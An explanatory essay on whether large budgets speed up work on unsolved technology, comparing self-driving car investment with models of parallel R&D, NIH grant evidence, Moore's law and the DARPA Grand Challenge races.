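# Can money buy progress in a new technology? Self-driving cars compared with the atomic bomb and the Moon landing

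## What does it mean to say that money can or cannot buy progress?

Economists of technology disagree about whether a large budget reliably speeds up the development of something nobody yet knows how to build. Self-driving cars are the fullest recent case. From about 2010, carmakers, technology companies and investors spent heavily on them, then missed their promised dates by years and closed many of the programmes. But driverless taxis now carry passengers in cities such as Phoenix and San Francisco. A partner at the consulting firm McKinsey, quoted in All About Industries, called the service "beyond the pilot stage".

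In October 2022 the mood about self-driving cars was close to despair. *Self-Driving Cars Are Going Nowhere* (Chafkin, 2022), a Bloomberg Businessweek feature, argued that the $100 billion the industry had spent had brought little progress. It quoted Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who had helped to start Google's self-driving project. He doubted that any other industry had "invested so many dollars in R&D" and "delivered so little", and guessed that the combined revenue of all the robotaxi and robotruck companies was closer to zero than to a million dollars. Jalopnik reprinted the passage in *$100 Billion And 10 Years Of Development Later*. Within days, *A long, cold winter is here for self-driving cars* (Oreskovic, 2022) predicted a downturn in Fortune. Ford and Volkswagen stopped funding Argo AI, the driving-software company they had backed together, and it closed. By the end of the month,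 *It's time to admit self-driving cars aren't going to happen* (Etherington, 2022) argued in TechCrunch that the technology would never reach any "omnipresent scale" in its readers' lifetimes.

### What counts as self-driving

Much of the confusion about what the money bought comes from treating driver assistance and driverless operation as one product. Driver assistance helps a human who remains in charge. Driverless operation means the car drives on public roads with nobody in it able to take over, though remote staff may still give advice. A robotaxi is a driverless taxi.

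SAE International, an engineering body, sets the usual scale for driving automation, from level 0, where the human does everything, to level 5, where the car drives itself everywhere. At levels 1 and 2 the car helps with steering, speed or both. The Bank of America Institute (2025) explains that at level 2 the driver must still watch the road at all times, while at level 3 the driver may look away but must take over when alerted. A level 4 car, such as a robotaxi, does all the driving, but only under certain conditions, such as on the streets of one city in decent weather.

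Product names have added to the confusion about what counts as self-driving. In a February 2022 Washington Post article, *Companies are racing to make self-driving cars. But why?*, Zipper complained that Tesla was selling a driver-assistance system under the name "Full Self-Driving". According to The Conversation, the option cost $15,000 and its buyers accepted all the risk. At the end of 2022, nobody in the United States could buy a car at level 3 or above.

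A demonstration is a long way from a product. In 2004 DARPA, the American military's research agency, offered $1 million to any team whose vehicle could finish a 150-mile desert course, and the best entrant drove a little over seven miles. A Stanford team won the second contest, and Google hired its leader in 2007. So cars could drive themselves along a chosen route more than fifteen years before Levandowski's complaint, but a taxi has to handle the routes its passengers choose, all day, with nobody on board to catch its mistakes.

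Simple arithmetic shows how large that gap is. Suppose, for illustration, that a car handles 99 of every 100 junctions correctly and that its errors are independent. On a demonstration route with ten junctions, it will make no mistake about nine times in ten. As a taxi crossing 300 junctions a day, it will get through only about one day in twenty without an error. As a real example of the problem, Phil Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, told Zipper about a system that was 99 percent accurate but had trouble with the colour yellow, so it missed cyclists in yellow coats and construction workers in yellow jackets.

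### What the $100 billion counts

Chafkin credited the famous sum to "a McKinsey & Co. report" without naming it. Zipper had used the same figure eight months earlier, also crediting McKinsey. It most likely comes from McKinsey's *Mobility's future*, which the trade press was already covering in May 2021. *McKinsey reveals the $bns spent on mobility* (Spencer, 2021) gives the main numbers.

McKinsey's analysts added up nearly $330 billion that investors had put into more than 2,000 companies since 2010. They sorted the money under four headings: autonomous vehicles, connectivity, electric vehicles and "smart mobility", which in practice meant mostly ride-hailing apps. Autonomous vehicles and smart mobility together came to $206 billion. To split that pair one has to go to MHP's *Close the Autonomous Gap* (2023), a consultancy's white paper with a chart of the four sums, two of which are $106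 billion and $100 billion. The larger must be autonomous vehicles. McKinsey put ride-hailing at $83 billion and at over 80 percent of smart mobility, which works if smart mobility is 100 and fails if it is 106. (The same McKinsey article contains another "over $100 billion", for seventeen technologies that include batteries. If Bloomberg meant that one, the figure fits self-driving even worse.)

There really was a $106 billion heading, but it mostly covered things other than research into driverless cars. Semiconductor companies accounted for $51 billion and makers of driver-assistance parts for $36 billion, which leaves about $19 billion for everything else. An earlier edition of the tally, *Start me up* (Holland-Letz, Kloss and colleagues, 2019), counted just $13.5 billion for driving software and mapping, the part most people have in mind when they ask why the cars could not drive.

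Takeovers also raised the total. McKinsey's *Looking under the hood*, the 2025 edition, lists the chip designer Arm, at $31.5 billion, and Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance technology, at $17.4 billion, among the large deals. Both were in the count by 2019, when SoftBank's stake in Arm already stood at about $30 billion. Together they would make up close to half of the $106 billion. The price paid in a takeover goes to the old shareholders, so even a sensible purchase does not itself pay for more engineers.

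In the other direction, the tally leaves out the large sums companies spent in their own laboratories. The first edition of McKinsey's *111 Mrd. US-Dollar seit 2010* put carmakers' research budgets at $77 billion for 2016, compared with $31 billion of deals by all investors that year, though most of the $77 billion had nothing to do with self-driving. McKinsey later estimated that carmakers had allocated over $200 billion to in-house work on the four headings since 2014, about 80 percent of it on electric vehicles, so perhaps $40 billion went to the other three combined. The tally also omits what Google spent on its own project before the project took outside investors.

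Other estimates counted different things. Brookings' *Gauging investment in self-driving cars* (2017) found nearly $80 billion in announced deals in under three years, and warned that company accounts have no separate line for this kind of research. David Welch of Bloomberg, quoted in Brasuell's *Autonomous Vehicle Industry Hits a Bump in the Road* (2022), wrote in the same month as Chafkin that companies had spent around $75 billion developing the technology. Because Welch's figure is for spending, it is probably the better one to compare with Levandowski's remark. Nobody knows the true total. In 2023, The Conversation wrongly described the $100 billion as "venture capital", because venture and private-equity firms supplied only about 65 percent of the money in McKinsey's whole tally, and technology companies supplied most of the rest.

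This correction does little to answer Levandowski's criticism of the industry, since revenue near zero in 2022 would be a dreadful return on even a quarter of the sum. But it matters to anyone reasoning from the case, because "they spent $100 billion on the problem and failed" is a much stronger premise than "they spent some unknown number of tens of billions, part of it on chips and cameras".

### Two kinds of problem

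Money can speed up a task that people already know how to do. A family that wants its house painted by Friday, for example, can hire four painters instead of two. This is a known-method problem, meaning that people already know from theory or past practice what to build, and only engineering and production remain. Even then, money can't remove every delay, since the second coat of paint can't go on until the first has dried.

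A man with a bad back that no doctor can explain can pay for more specialists, scans and kinds of exercise, and one of them may help. But he can't simply pay for the treatment that works, because nobody knows which one that is. This is an unknown-method problem. Real projects usually contain some of both kinds of problem, and it can take years to find out how much of each. In 2017, Brookings reported a consensus that wide use of self-driving cars was a matter of "years rather than decades". People make that kind of forecast when they think the method is known, as it is for painting a house.

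### Four claims in one phrase

"Money buys progress" may mean that spending makes success more likely, that it brings success sooner, that the result is worth its price, or that the biggest spender ends up with it. People switch between these meanings without noticing. Each can be true while the other three are false, as a few invented cases show.

A foundation might renew a laboratory's grant every five years. The renewals make eventual success more likely, because the team would disband without them. But they do not speed up the work, the total cost may exceed the value of the discovery, and a rival that spent less may make the discovery first.

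A town pays double for night shifts on its new bridge and opens it a year early. Nobody doubted that the bridge would stand. The extra wages cost more than a year of tolls, and the next town, which has firmer ground, opened its own bridge sooner for half the money.

Suppose a company keeps two engineers on a hard problem for ten years. Then a university publishes the missing idea, and the engineers turn it into a product. The company spent far less than its competitors, but the salaries it paid did not make the idea more likely or bring it sooner.

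Finally, suppose a rich firm pays far too much for a start-up that is weeks from success. The biggest spender now owns the technology, but the technology arrives on the same day it would have without the purchase.

Separating these claims shows that the pessimists of 2022 had different complaints. Levandowski complained that so much money had been spent with nothing to sell. Etherington doubted that self-driving cars would arrive at all, at least on a scale that ordinary people would notice. The robotaxis now on the road are strong evidence against Etherington's view, though they are still far from widespread. They are much weaker evidence against Levandowski's, because a service can operate without ever earning back what it cost.

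Whether money brings a technology sooner is the hardest part to pin down, as the industry's own forecasts show. In McKinsey's *What's next for autonomous vehicles?*, a late-2021 survey of 75 executives, most expected private cars to manage level 4 driving on motorways by 2024 or 2025, and robotaxis to operate at scale in 2026 or later. Many put the development cost of an early level 4 product at roughly $0.6 billion to $1.5 billion, and that of robotaxis at perhaps five times as much, or $3 billion to $7.5 billion. In February 2026 one robotaxi company, Google's sister firm Waymo, raised $16 billion in a single round, according to MUFG's *Tech and AI as a Pervasive M&A Driver* (2026), though the figures aren't directly comparable because some of that money will go on cars and depots. McKinsey's third survey of the industry, *Where to next?*, reports lengthening timelines and rising development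 costs. Investment continued over the same years, and McKinsey's *The road ahead for mobility investment* put the autonomous category at $231 billion by mid-2025, more than double the 2021 figure.

Money may have sped up progress even though the predicted dates slipped. The forecasts may have been too optimistic to begin with, and nobody can observe what would have happened without the investment. But the surveys do undermine the idea that the people in charge knew how much that progress would cost.

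### Would twice the money have helped?

A good way to find out whether someone thinks money can buy progress in self-driving cars is to ask whether driverless taxis would have come earlier if investors had put in twice as much in 2015.

People who think of research as a search believe that money can buy progress. If nobody knows which method will work, a poor team must try them one after another, while a rich one can fund parallel approaches, meaning several methods at once. Money also buys test cars, recorded miles and computing, which allow more attempts with each method. The executives in McKinsey's 2021 survey talked this way when they put a price on each kind of vehicle. On this view, not knowing the method makes progress riskier and more expensive, but a bigger budget still brings the date forward. The argument holds only if the attempts really differ from each other and at least one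 of them is feasible at the time.

Sceptics answer that twice the money would have bought twice as many cars with the same inadequate software. They argue that engineers can build fast when they know what to build. The physicists of the Manhattan Project had the theory, so that crash programme proves little about cases where the theory is missing. Koopman's description of machine learning as "brittle", and poor with things it has not seen before, fits this view. If the method cannot handle the unfamiliar, more of it will fail in the same way. But it is far easier to tell afterwards than beforehand whether a problem lacks a theory. The sceptics also have to explain why the money could not have paid somebody to look for a better method.

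Others think that doubling the budget is the wrong test. They think the project lacked a discovery that had to come from outside, at a pace its own budget hardly affected. In the meantime, money can keep a competent team together to use the discovery when it comes. One candidate is generative AI, where most of the advances were made by people who were not working on cars. According to McKinsey's *Reinventing autonomous driving in the age of generative AI*, these advances are now speeding a shift to systems that learn to drive directly from large amounts of data. Welch made a similar diagnosis in 2022. He blamed the "short patience of public markets" and rising interest rates, and thought that such a radical technology belonged with daring venture capitalists. If that is right, the size of the budget in 2015 mattered less than whether anyone was still paying in 2023. But a backer can say the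 same of any failing project, including one for which no discovery is coming.

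## When does extra money shorten the search for an unknown method?

Economists studied the question of the doubled budget long before driverless taxis. In the 1950s the American armed forces often paid several firms to develop rival versions of the same aircraft or missile. Richard Nelson, an economist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force, concluded that this duplication often wasn't wasteful.

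### Why a second prototype can pay for itself

Nelson (1959) argues in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* that trying several approaches in parallel makes most sense when the advance is large, nobody can tell which design is best, and a prototype costs little compared with the finished system. He published the argument as an article in 1961, and Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, works through that article's main example numerically.

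An air force wants a new fighter. Building and flying a prototype of any design costs $10 million and takes 20 months. The flight tests show whether the design is good or poor, and the chance that it is good is 40 percent. A good design needs another $50 million and 20 months. The engineers can make a poor one work too, but that takes $100 million and 50 months.

With one prototype, the expected cost is 10 + 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 100, or $90 million, and the expected time is 58 months. With two prototypes, the chance that at least one is good rises to 64 percent. The expected cost is then 20 + 0.64 × 50 + 0.36 × 100, or $88 million, and the expected time is 50.8 months. The second prototype therefore saves $2 million and about seven months. A third shortens the expected time further but raises the expected cost to about $91 million. Nelson found it worth buying if a month of delay costs the Air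 Force $1 million.

The air force gains by paying for several designs while they are cheap, then dropping all but one before the expensive stage begins. If the flight tests gave no hint of the later cost, the money spent on extra prototypes would be wasted. *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* states that the strategy works only if early work reduces the uncertainty substantially. The wartime atomic bomb project, which started with five ways of making its explosive material, is the most famous example of this strategy.

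Scherer objected that Nelson, in his example, compared parallel prototypes only with a single prototype. An air force in no hurry could build one, and build another only if the first disappointed. With up to three tries in a row, the expected cost is $80.4 million, less than for any of Nelson's parallel plans, but the expected time is 65.7 months, so finishing sooner does cost more.

### The rising price of haste

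Scherer (1966) had worked out the general case decades earlier in *Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects*, which considers problems for which engineers can list many possible methods, each unlikely to work. Thomas Edison, by one account, tested 1,600 materials for the filament of his light bulb. In the basic version, every method has the same chance of working, costs the same and takes one period to try, and one success is enough.

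Suppose the list has ten methods, each with a one-in-five chance of working. The chance that at least one of them works is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89 percent, whatever the order of the trials. Engineers who try one method per period and stop at the first success will run about 4.5 trials on average. If they try all ten at once, they finish after one period but pay for ten trials. If they try five at once, and the other five only if those fail, on average they pay for 6.6 trials and finish in 1.3 periods.

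Cutting the wait from 4.5 periods to 1.3 therefore takes about two extra trials, and cutting the last third of a period takes more than three. Scherer proved that, under his assumptions, each further reduction in time costs more than the one before, so a crash programme, which accepts much higher cost to finish sooner, pays most for the last few months it saves.

The extra cost of rushing also grows with the chance of success that the funder wants. Scherer compared running every trial at once with spreading the trials over 25 periods. Running them all at once costs about 1.4 times as much for a 50 percent chance of overall success, and about 4.3 times as much for a 99 percent chance.

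The case for patience is stronger when engineers can use what they learn from one failure in the next attempt, which they can't do if all the attempts start at once. But teams working at the same time may share ideas and expensive equipment. Scherer accepted that, for this reason, a very slow project might finish later and cost more than a faster one. General Bernard Schriever, who ran the Air Force's ballistic missile programme, went further and told Scherer that the fastest way was always the cheapest. Schriever was probably thinking of overheads, since a slower project has to pay for its buildings and managers for longer.

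Scherer concluded that a funder should run many approaches at once if success will bring large benefits every year, because each year of delay loses those benefits. If the benefits are small, the funder should go through the approaches slowly. He also found that the cheapest way to reach a given chance of success by a given date is to start with few trials and add more later, since an early success may make the rest unnecessary. With 60 trials over six periods, the best schedule was 6, 7, 8, 10, 12 and 17. It cost only about 3 percent less than an even schedule, so in his model the timing of the trials matters much less than their number.

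Both economists assumed a list of methods, at least one of which had a real chance of working. When the method is unknown, a funder may not have such a list.

### A search that money shortens for free

A simpler model illustrates what happens when that assumption fails. Suppose each team has the same small chance of finding the method in any month, however long it has been trying. One team needs 20 years on average and costs $100 million a year. The teams work independently, and all stop when one succeeds.

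Two teams have twice the chance of success in any month, so they need ten years on average, and *n* teams need 20/*n* years. The bill is the number of teams times $100 million times the wait:

*n* × $100 million × 20/*n* = $2 billion

The *n* cancels, so the total cost doesn't depend on the number of teams. Ten teams cost ten times as much per year but finish in a tenth of the time, and a hundred teams finish in 0.2 years, or about ten weeks, for the same $2 billion. Scherer's engineers pay more for speed because they don't learn until the end of the period that nine of their ten trials were unnecessary, while these teams all stop as soon as one succeeds.

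Because of luck, the actual wait can be much shorter or longer than the average. A single team has a 37 percent chance of still having found nothing after 20 years. After ten years without a result, its expected remaining wait is still 20 years, because in this model a team neither learns from its failures nor runs out of ideas.

### A discovery that has to come from outside

Now suppose that the method cannot work without a discovery that has to come from outside the project, such as a new material or a faster kind of computer. The discovery takes ten years on average to arrive. Until then none of the teams can succeed, but the funder keeps paying them all.

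| Teams | Average wait, nothing missing | Total cost | Average wait, input missing | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 years | $2 billion | 30 years | $3 billion |
| 10 | 2 years | $2 billion | 12 years | $12 billion |
| 100 | 0.2 years | $2 billion | 10.2 years | $102 billion |

The average wait with *n* teams is now 10 + 20/*n* years. Extra teams shorten only the 20/*n* part, so no budget can bring the average below ten years. The total cost is $2 billion for the search itself plus $1 billion per team for the ten years in which no team can succeed.

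The gain from adding teams shrinks gradually. Going from one team to ten saves 18 years for $9 billion, or half a billion dollars for each year saved. Going from ten to a hundred saves 1.8 years for $90 billion, or $50 billion for each year saved. Someone who saw the first increase work could easily expect the same from the second.

Scherer's point about the size of the prize applies here too. If arriving a year earlier is worth *B* billion dollars, the best number of teams for the funder is the square root of 20*B*. For *B* = 5, that is ten teams. A hundred teams would be best only if each year were worth $500 billion. When the method is already known, the model has no such limit, because each added team saves time without raising the total cost.

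A funder could spend far less by keeping one team on for the ten years, at a cost of $1 billion, and hiring 99 more on the day the input arrives. The search then costs the usual $2 billion. The total wait is 10.2 years, the same as with a hundred teams from the start, but the bill is $3 billion instead of $102 billion. The real saving would be smaller, because nobody can hire 99 good teams in a day and people often recognise a decisive discovery only some years later. But most of the difference between the two bills comes from when the money is spent, which a funder can partly control.

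A funder doesn't know in advance whether an input is missing, but the model provides a partial test. If nothing is missing, a hundred independent teams have less than one chance in a hundred of all failing for a year. A single team would fail for a year 95 times in 100, so the funder learns almost nothing from its failure. If all hundred fail, the funder has reason to doubt its assumptions, but it can't tell whether an input is missing or the problem is just fifty times harder than it thought. More teams would help if the problem is only harder.

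### When the teams overlap

The model also depends on the teams trying different things. Suppose a hundred teams fall into ten groups, and every team in a group tries the same thing. The search then moves only as fast as it would with ten teams, but the funder still pays for a hundred. Even if no input is missing, it takes two years instead of ten weeks and costs $20 billion instead of $2 billion.

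Overlap of this kind is common. Scherer observed that when one organisation runs several approaches in parallel, those approaches tend to stay close to the ideas its senior people favour. His example was the Air Force's early fixation on heat sinks to protect missile warheads as they fell back through the atmosphere. Separate organisations may overlap almost as much. Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin pointed out in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* that the possible approaches to a problem are often public knowledge, so rival laboratories choose from much the same set.

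Research teams can duplicate each other's work by chance, without copying. In his 2011 paper Scherer simulated research projects as darts thrown at random at a board with 100 squares. Of 100 darts, about 36 landed on a square that another dart had already hit. Some duplication is worth funding, as Pankaj Tandon argued in *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research*, because a second attempt raises the chance of success. But firms that compete for the same discovery may duplicate one another more than is good for society.

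Extra money also shortens the search less when discoveries must be made in order and teams keep their results secret. Suppose the 20 years consist of four discoveries, each of which takes one team five years on average and cannot start until the previous one is complete. If teams publish each discovery immediately, a hundred teams still finish in 0.2 years. If they keep their results secret, each team has to make all four discoveries itself, so the fastest of the hundred needs about 3.7 years and the total cost rises to $37 billion.

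Some steps also take a fixed time. Suppose each of the four rounds takes four years of searching and a one-year trial that nobody can shorten, such as a winter and a summer of road tests. One team still needs 20 years. Ten teams need 5.6 years, and a hundred need a little over four, because the four trials have to happen one after another.

### Can money make the missing input?

People who believe in big budgets have two good answers to this model. The first is that money can shorten the ten-year wait. If a project lacks a battery, its backers can pay chemists to invent one. In 1969 the economic historian Nathan Rosenberg described technical bottlenecks as "focusing devices" that draw inventors to the part holding everything else up. On this view, even a large programme that gets stuck is useful to others, because it reveals the bottleneck.

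Extra money shortens the search more when fewer teams are already looking. Suppose a thousand teams are searching for a missing input and will need ten years on average to find it. Adding ten teams cuts that to 9.9 years. If only two teams are searching and would also need ten years, adding ten cuts it to 1.7 years. So extra money can probably produce an input that few teams are looking for, but not one that many are. Funders also have to know what to look for, and when the method is unknown, the missing piece often has no name until somebody finds it.

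The other answer is that money keeps a competent team together until the discovery comes, while a company that dissolved its team must start by hiring. Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal made the classic argument in their 1989 article "Innovation and Learning: The Two Faces of R&D". They argued that a firm's own research produces new results and also keeps the firm able to understand and use other people's. Supporters often mention deep learning, the training of large neural networks, which came to the car programmes from outside.

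The argument is strong, but it justifies only a modest team. In the example, keeping one team on standby for the ten years costs $1 billion. If assembling a team from nothing takes three years, the standby team brings the result forward by three years, and $1 billion is a decent price for that. The other 99 teams would bring it forward hardly any further. They might help their owner beat a rival, but the public gets the technology at much the same time whoever wins.

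### What lucky grants produced

These ideas are hard to test on real projects because, as Scherer noted in 1966, nobody can repeat a research project under controlled conditions with a different budget. Economists have instead had to look for cases in which money arrived more or less by chance.

The best of these studies, *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019), uses the funding rules of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of medical research. Committees of scientists, each covering one scientific topic, score the grant applications. Each NIH institute, covering one group of diseases, then funds its applications in order of rank until the money runs out. Applications just above and below the cut-off are about equally good, and small accidents of ranking decide which ones get funded.

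The economists looked at the 25 applications on each side of the cut-off. A research area should win about half of its applications in that band, so any more was a windfall. They checked that a windfall in one year did not predict the area's funding in the year before or after, as it would have if the NIH had been favouring promising areas. They then counted private firms' patents on work related to each area, up to 2012, by tracing the scientific articles that the patents cite.

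An extra $10 million for a research area led to 2.7 more private patents, with a wide margin of error that runs from about zero to a little over five. A simpler comparison that does not rely on the windfalls gave 3.6, with a much narrower margin. Either way, public money did not simply replace research that firms would have paid for themselves, because then the number of patents would not have risen.

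The $10 million produced about 1.4 extra patents in the disease area that received it and 2.2 in other disease areas, though the two counts partly overlap. Economists call the patents in other areas a spillover, a benefit of research that goes to people who did not pay for it. Through spillovers, a field can get an input it was missing from research that someone else funded. Public money therefore does create many missing inputs, but a funder cannot ensure that one arrives for a chosen disease by a chosen date.

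The results were also slow and rarely reached patients. Only 20 percent of NIH grants made between 1980 and 1985 produced research relevant to a patent within ten years, though grants from the early 1990s were on track for nearly 40 percent. Even after 20 years, fewer than 5 percent of grants had contributed research to a patent on an approved drug. The study measured the effect of a little more money for applications near the cut-off, so it can't show what a tenfold increase would do.

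In a 2025 follow-up in *Science*, researchers studied the opposite question, what a smaller budget would have lost. Clancy, a member of the team, explains in *What if the NIH had been 40% smaller?* that they took the grants from 1980 to 2007 and marked the 40 percent with the worst scores, which a smaller NIH would have refused. They then looked for links between those grants and drugs that regulators approved after 2000. Fourteen drugs have patents that directly acknowledge one of the marked grants, and more than half of all the drugs have patents that cite at least one article that came out of them.

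MIT News' *How federal research support has helped create life-changing medicines* described these drugs as "connected to" research that the cut would probably have ended. That wording is fair, because a citation doesn't prove that the drug needed the article. Patents in the 2019 study cited 14 articles on average, and another laboratory might have published the same result a year or two later. The connection still makes it harder to believe that reviewers can spot the useful projects in advance and save the rest of the money.

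The best recent evidence on timing covers the whole economy. In *The Returns to Government R&D* (2023, revised December 2025), Fieldhouse and Mertens classified every significant postwar change in the research budgets of five large US agencies. They found that more funding for non-defence research raised business productivity in the long run, with a return to society of 140 to 210 percent. Clancy explains in *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth* that when the accumulated stock of federal research grows by 1 percent, national productivity tends to be about 0.2 percent higher 8 to 15 years later.

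The Dallas Fed, the regional central bank where Mertens works, reports that productivity starts to climb after about eight years and stays higher for at least 15. *The Social Returns to Public R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2025) models what would happen if Congress paid out all the research money it authorised in the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law on semiconductors and science. It predicts some productivity gain within a few years, and a gain of 0.2 to 0.4 percent after seven years or more.

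These returns are large enough that it is hard to argue research money does nothing. But they are slow, and most start-up investors are unwilling to wait eight years. The studies also average over thousands of projects, where successes in one field make up for dead ends in another, so an investor who has put everything into one unknown method cannot count on the average return.

### The price of changing subject

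A funder who wants a hundred teams on a problem has to draw nearly all of them away from other work. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) measured what it takes to get researchers to switch topics. The NIH runs open competitions, but it also sometimes sets money aside for a narrow topic. *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented* (Myers, 2019) gives the usual sum as $2 million to $3 million, and its examples include therapies for opioid abuse and brain tumours in children.

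Myers knew which scientists did and did not apply to each of these calls and how much money was on offer, and he estimated how many rivals each applicant would expect. He used software to compare each scientist's earlier articles with the text of the call, giving most weight to rare terms that appeared in both. He then used the scientists' choices to work out how much extra money made up for a less familiar subject.

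Persuading a scientist to move one standard deviation away from their previous work, a fairly small step, required about four times the usual funding. The summary of an early version of Myers's paper, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), gives the sum as an extra $1 million a year. In an appendix, Myers illustrates the distance with a researcher who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. The step is roughly the difference between moving on to a dengue vaccine in monkeys and moving on to a vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV.

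Changing subject is hard for scientists partly because single pieces of laboratory apparatus often cost over $100,000, and partly because the knowledge they need takes years to acquire. They also have preferences about what to study. Myers calculated that to change subject by 30 percent, a scientist would expect about $4 million, more than any common NIH grant provides. Scientists who won the targeted grants did shift towards the topic and published more than equally good applicants who lost, but both effects faded after four to five years.

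This is a problem for the idea that money can easily buy parallel approaches. In the simple model, the hundredth team costs as much as the first. But if a funder has to recruit each new team from work less related to the problem, each team costs more than the last, even when no input is missing. The cheapest teams to recruit are those whose work is already closest to the problem, so a funder in a hurry will tend to end up with teams that think alike.

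But Myers also found that the scientists who pursued the targeted grants were more productive than average, and he thought this might more than make up for the cost of switching. His subjects were academics in one country's medical system, whose careers depend on their reputation in a speciality. A company can hire people who already have the skill it wants, rather than persuade a heart specialist to study the brain.

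Newer evidence from energy research is more encouraging, and suggests that funders can recruit new people to a subject if they set out to do it. Popp, Gregoire-Zawilski and colleagues (2026), in *Government Funding and the Direction of Academic Energy Research*, compared scientists who won grants from the US Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation with similar scientists who did not. After winning, scientists published work closer to the grant's topic. The shift was largest for ARPA-E, an energy agency that deliberately looks for people from outside the field, and smaller for general calls for proposals.

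Money that recruits researchers may not make them work faster, though. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) asked academics across the United States how they would change their plans if given hypothetical grants of different sizes and lengths. Both larger and longer grants made researchers care less about speed. Myers and Tham infer that much of the racing in science is a race for funding, so scientists who already have the money can slow down. The grants were hypothetical, and some of the work from a slower laboratory may be better. Still, some scientists given more money to get a result sooner would take it as a reason to slow down.

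### Eighteen times the researchers

Computer chips seem to show that money can buy progress on schedule for decades. Engineers have doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years since the early 1970s, a pattern known as Moore's law. Each doubling required techniques nobody had used before, yet the industry delivered them so regularly that its customers planned around them.

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured how much research this regularity required. They treat the growth of a technology as the number of researchers multiplied by the productivity of each one. They count researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of highly educated workers, so that higher pay isn't counted as more research. Growth in chip density stayed roughly constant while the number of researchers behind it rose more than 18-fold, so the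 average researcher's contribution to that growth fell to about one eighteenth of what it was. They also found falling productivity in other industries and firms.

In terms of the simple model, a team's chance of success falls from one discovery to the next. The chip industry found the easier ideas first, so it needed more and more teams to find each new one on time. It could afford them because sales of each generation of chips paid for the search for the next. A project with nothing to sell has to get the extra money from another source.

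The study's finding that ideas have become harder to find depends on treating every doubling of the transistors on a chip as equal progress. A doubling in the early 1970s added a few thousand transistors to a chip, and one today adds billions, so a researcher now adds far more transistors than one did then. Treating doublings as equal is reasonable for economic growth, which economists measure in percentages, but someone who just wants a chip that can do a particular job may care about the absolute number. Part of the 18-fold rise may also come from rival firms solving the same problem separately, rather than from ideas becoming harder to find.

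Even so, a rise of that size is hard to explain away. If the industry had kept its research staff at its early-1970s size, and each researcher's productivity had fallen just as far, a doubling that takes two years would now take about 36 years. That figure is probably too high, because a smaller staff would have used up the easy ideas more slowly.

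## What did the money buy at each stage of self-driving?

The engineers who built the first self-driving vehicles needed faster chips, which researchers later produced. In 1986 a team at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh filled a Chevrolet van with computers and cameras and called it Navlab. It could follow a road by itself, but its computers interpreted each picture so slowly that it didn't reach about 20 miles an hour until the end of the decade.

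In 1995 two of the university's researchers, Dean Pomerleau and Todd Jochem, rode a later Navlab from Pittsburgh to San Diego. The computer steered for about 98 percent of the 2,850 miles, while the two men worked the accelerator and the brake. That would count as driver assistance today, but an observer then could reasonably have guessed that full self-driving was only a few years away.

American taxpayers funded much of this early work. *The Road to Self-driving Cars Is Full of Speed Bumps* (Fry, 2018) estimates that DARPA spent around half a billion dollars on universities and companies over two decades, or about $25 million a year. For that money the agency got trained people and many partial methods, but no vehicle the army could use. DARPA's *Grand Challenge 2004 Final Report* (2004) describes a few groups working on hard problems with programs that needed so much computing that the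 prototypes often moved very slowly. The groups assumed that Moore's law would later make them faster.

They worked on everything else while they waited for computers to become powerful enough. They were right to expect better chips, which held roughly 700 times as many transistors in 2005 as in 1986. Satellite positioning also improved without money from self-driving car projects. Until May 2000 the American government deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal, so positions could be wrong by 100 metres. When it stopped, the error fell to 10 or 20 metres.

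### The race nobody finished

In 2000 Congress set a goal that a third of the armed forces' ground combat vehicles should operate without a crew by 2015. DARPA decided that a prize was the quickest and cheapest way to speed up progress. It offered $1 million for the fastest vehicle to drive itself 142 miles through the Mojave Desert in under ten hours, and barred teams from spending federal money on their entries.

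DARPA received 106 applications and invited 25 teams to a trial on a 1.4-mile obstacle course. Twenty-one turned up, and eight vehicles completed the course. The agency let fifteen teams into the race, held on 13 March 2004.

Two of the vehicles withdrew before the start. Four more failed in the start area, including a high-school team's car that hit a wall and a vehicle that circled the wrong way. One flipped over at its first right-angled turn, and one got completely tangled in wire. Another left the route after three-quarters of a mile and sat for 90 minutes while its sensors searched for the way back.

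Only six vehicles got further than a mile. One of them stopped on a steep hill because its software didn't apply enough throttle. A rock the size of a football stopped another. Carnegie Mellon's entry, Sandstorm, went furthest, driving 7.4 miles before it veered off a mountain switchback and got caught on a bank of earth.

Anthony Levandowski, who later complained bitterly about the industry's spending, led a Berkeley team that built a self-driving motorbike. According to Fry, it fell over just after crossing the start line.

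The 2004 result was humiliating after two decades and half a billion dollars, but the failures were encouraging. Much of what went wrong, such as a weak throttle, locked brakes and a loose wire, was the kind of problem engineers knew how to fix but had not yet worked through on a complete vehicle.

### Eighteen months later

DARPA doubled the prize and ran the race again on 8 October 2005, over 132 miles. Stanford University's car, Stanley, won in 6 hours and 53 minutes. Two Carnegie Mellon vehicles and one from a Louisiana team also finished within the time limit. A fifth vehicle, a large truck called TerraMax, finished over the limit, after about 13 hours of driving. Of the 23 vehicles in the race, 21 went farther than any vehicle had in 2004.

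Teams did better in 2005 partly because they had more practice at making a whole vehicle work. DARPA published every team's technical paper, so newcomers could copy what had worked, and its staff visited 118 teams to watch their vehicles drive a short test course. According to Princeton's *2005 Grand Challenge*, the university's student team failed its visit in May because the car ran into several trashcans. By late August, after three months of work, the car drove the test perfectly. It went ten miles in the race, farther than any vehicle had gone the year before.

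Stanley also used new ideas. It measured the ground just ahead with lasers, and its software used those measurements to learn what safe ground looked like in its camera images. The camera could see farther than the lasers, so the car could go faster and still see far enough ahead.

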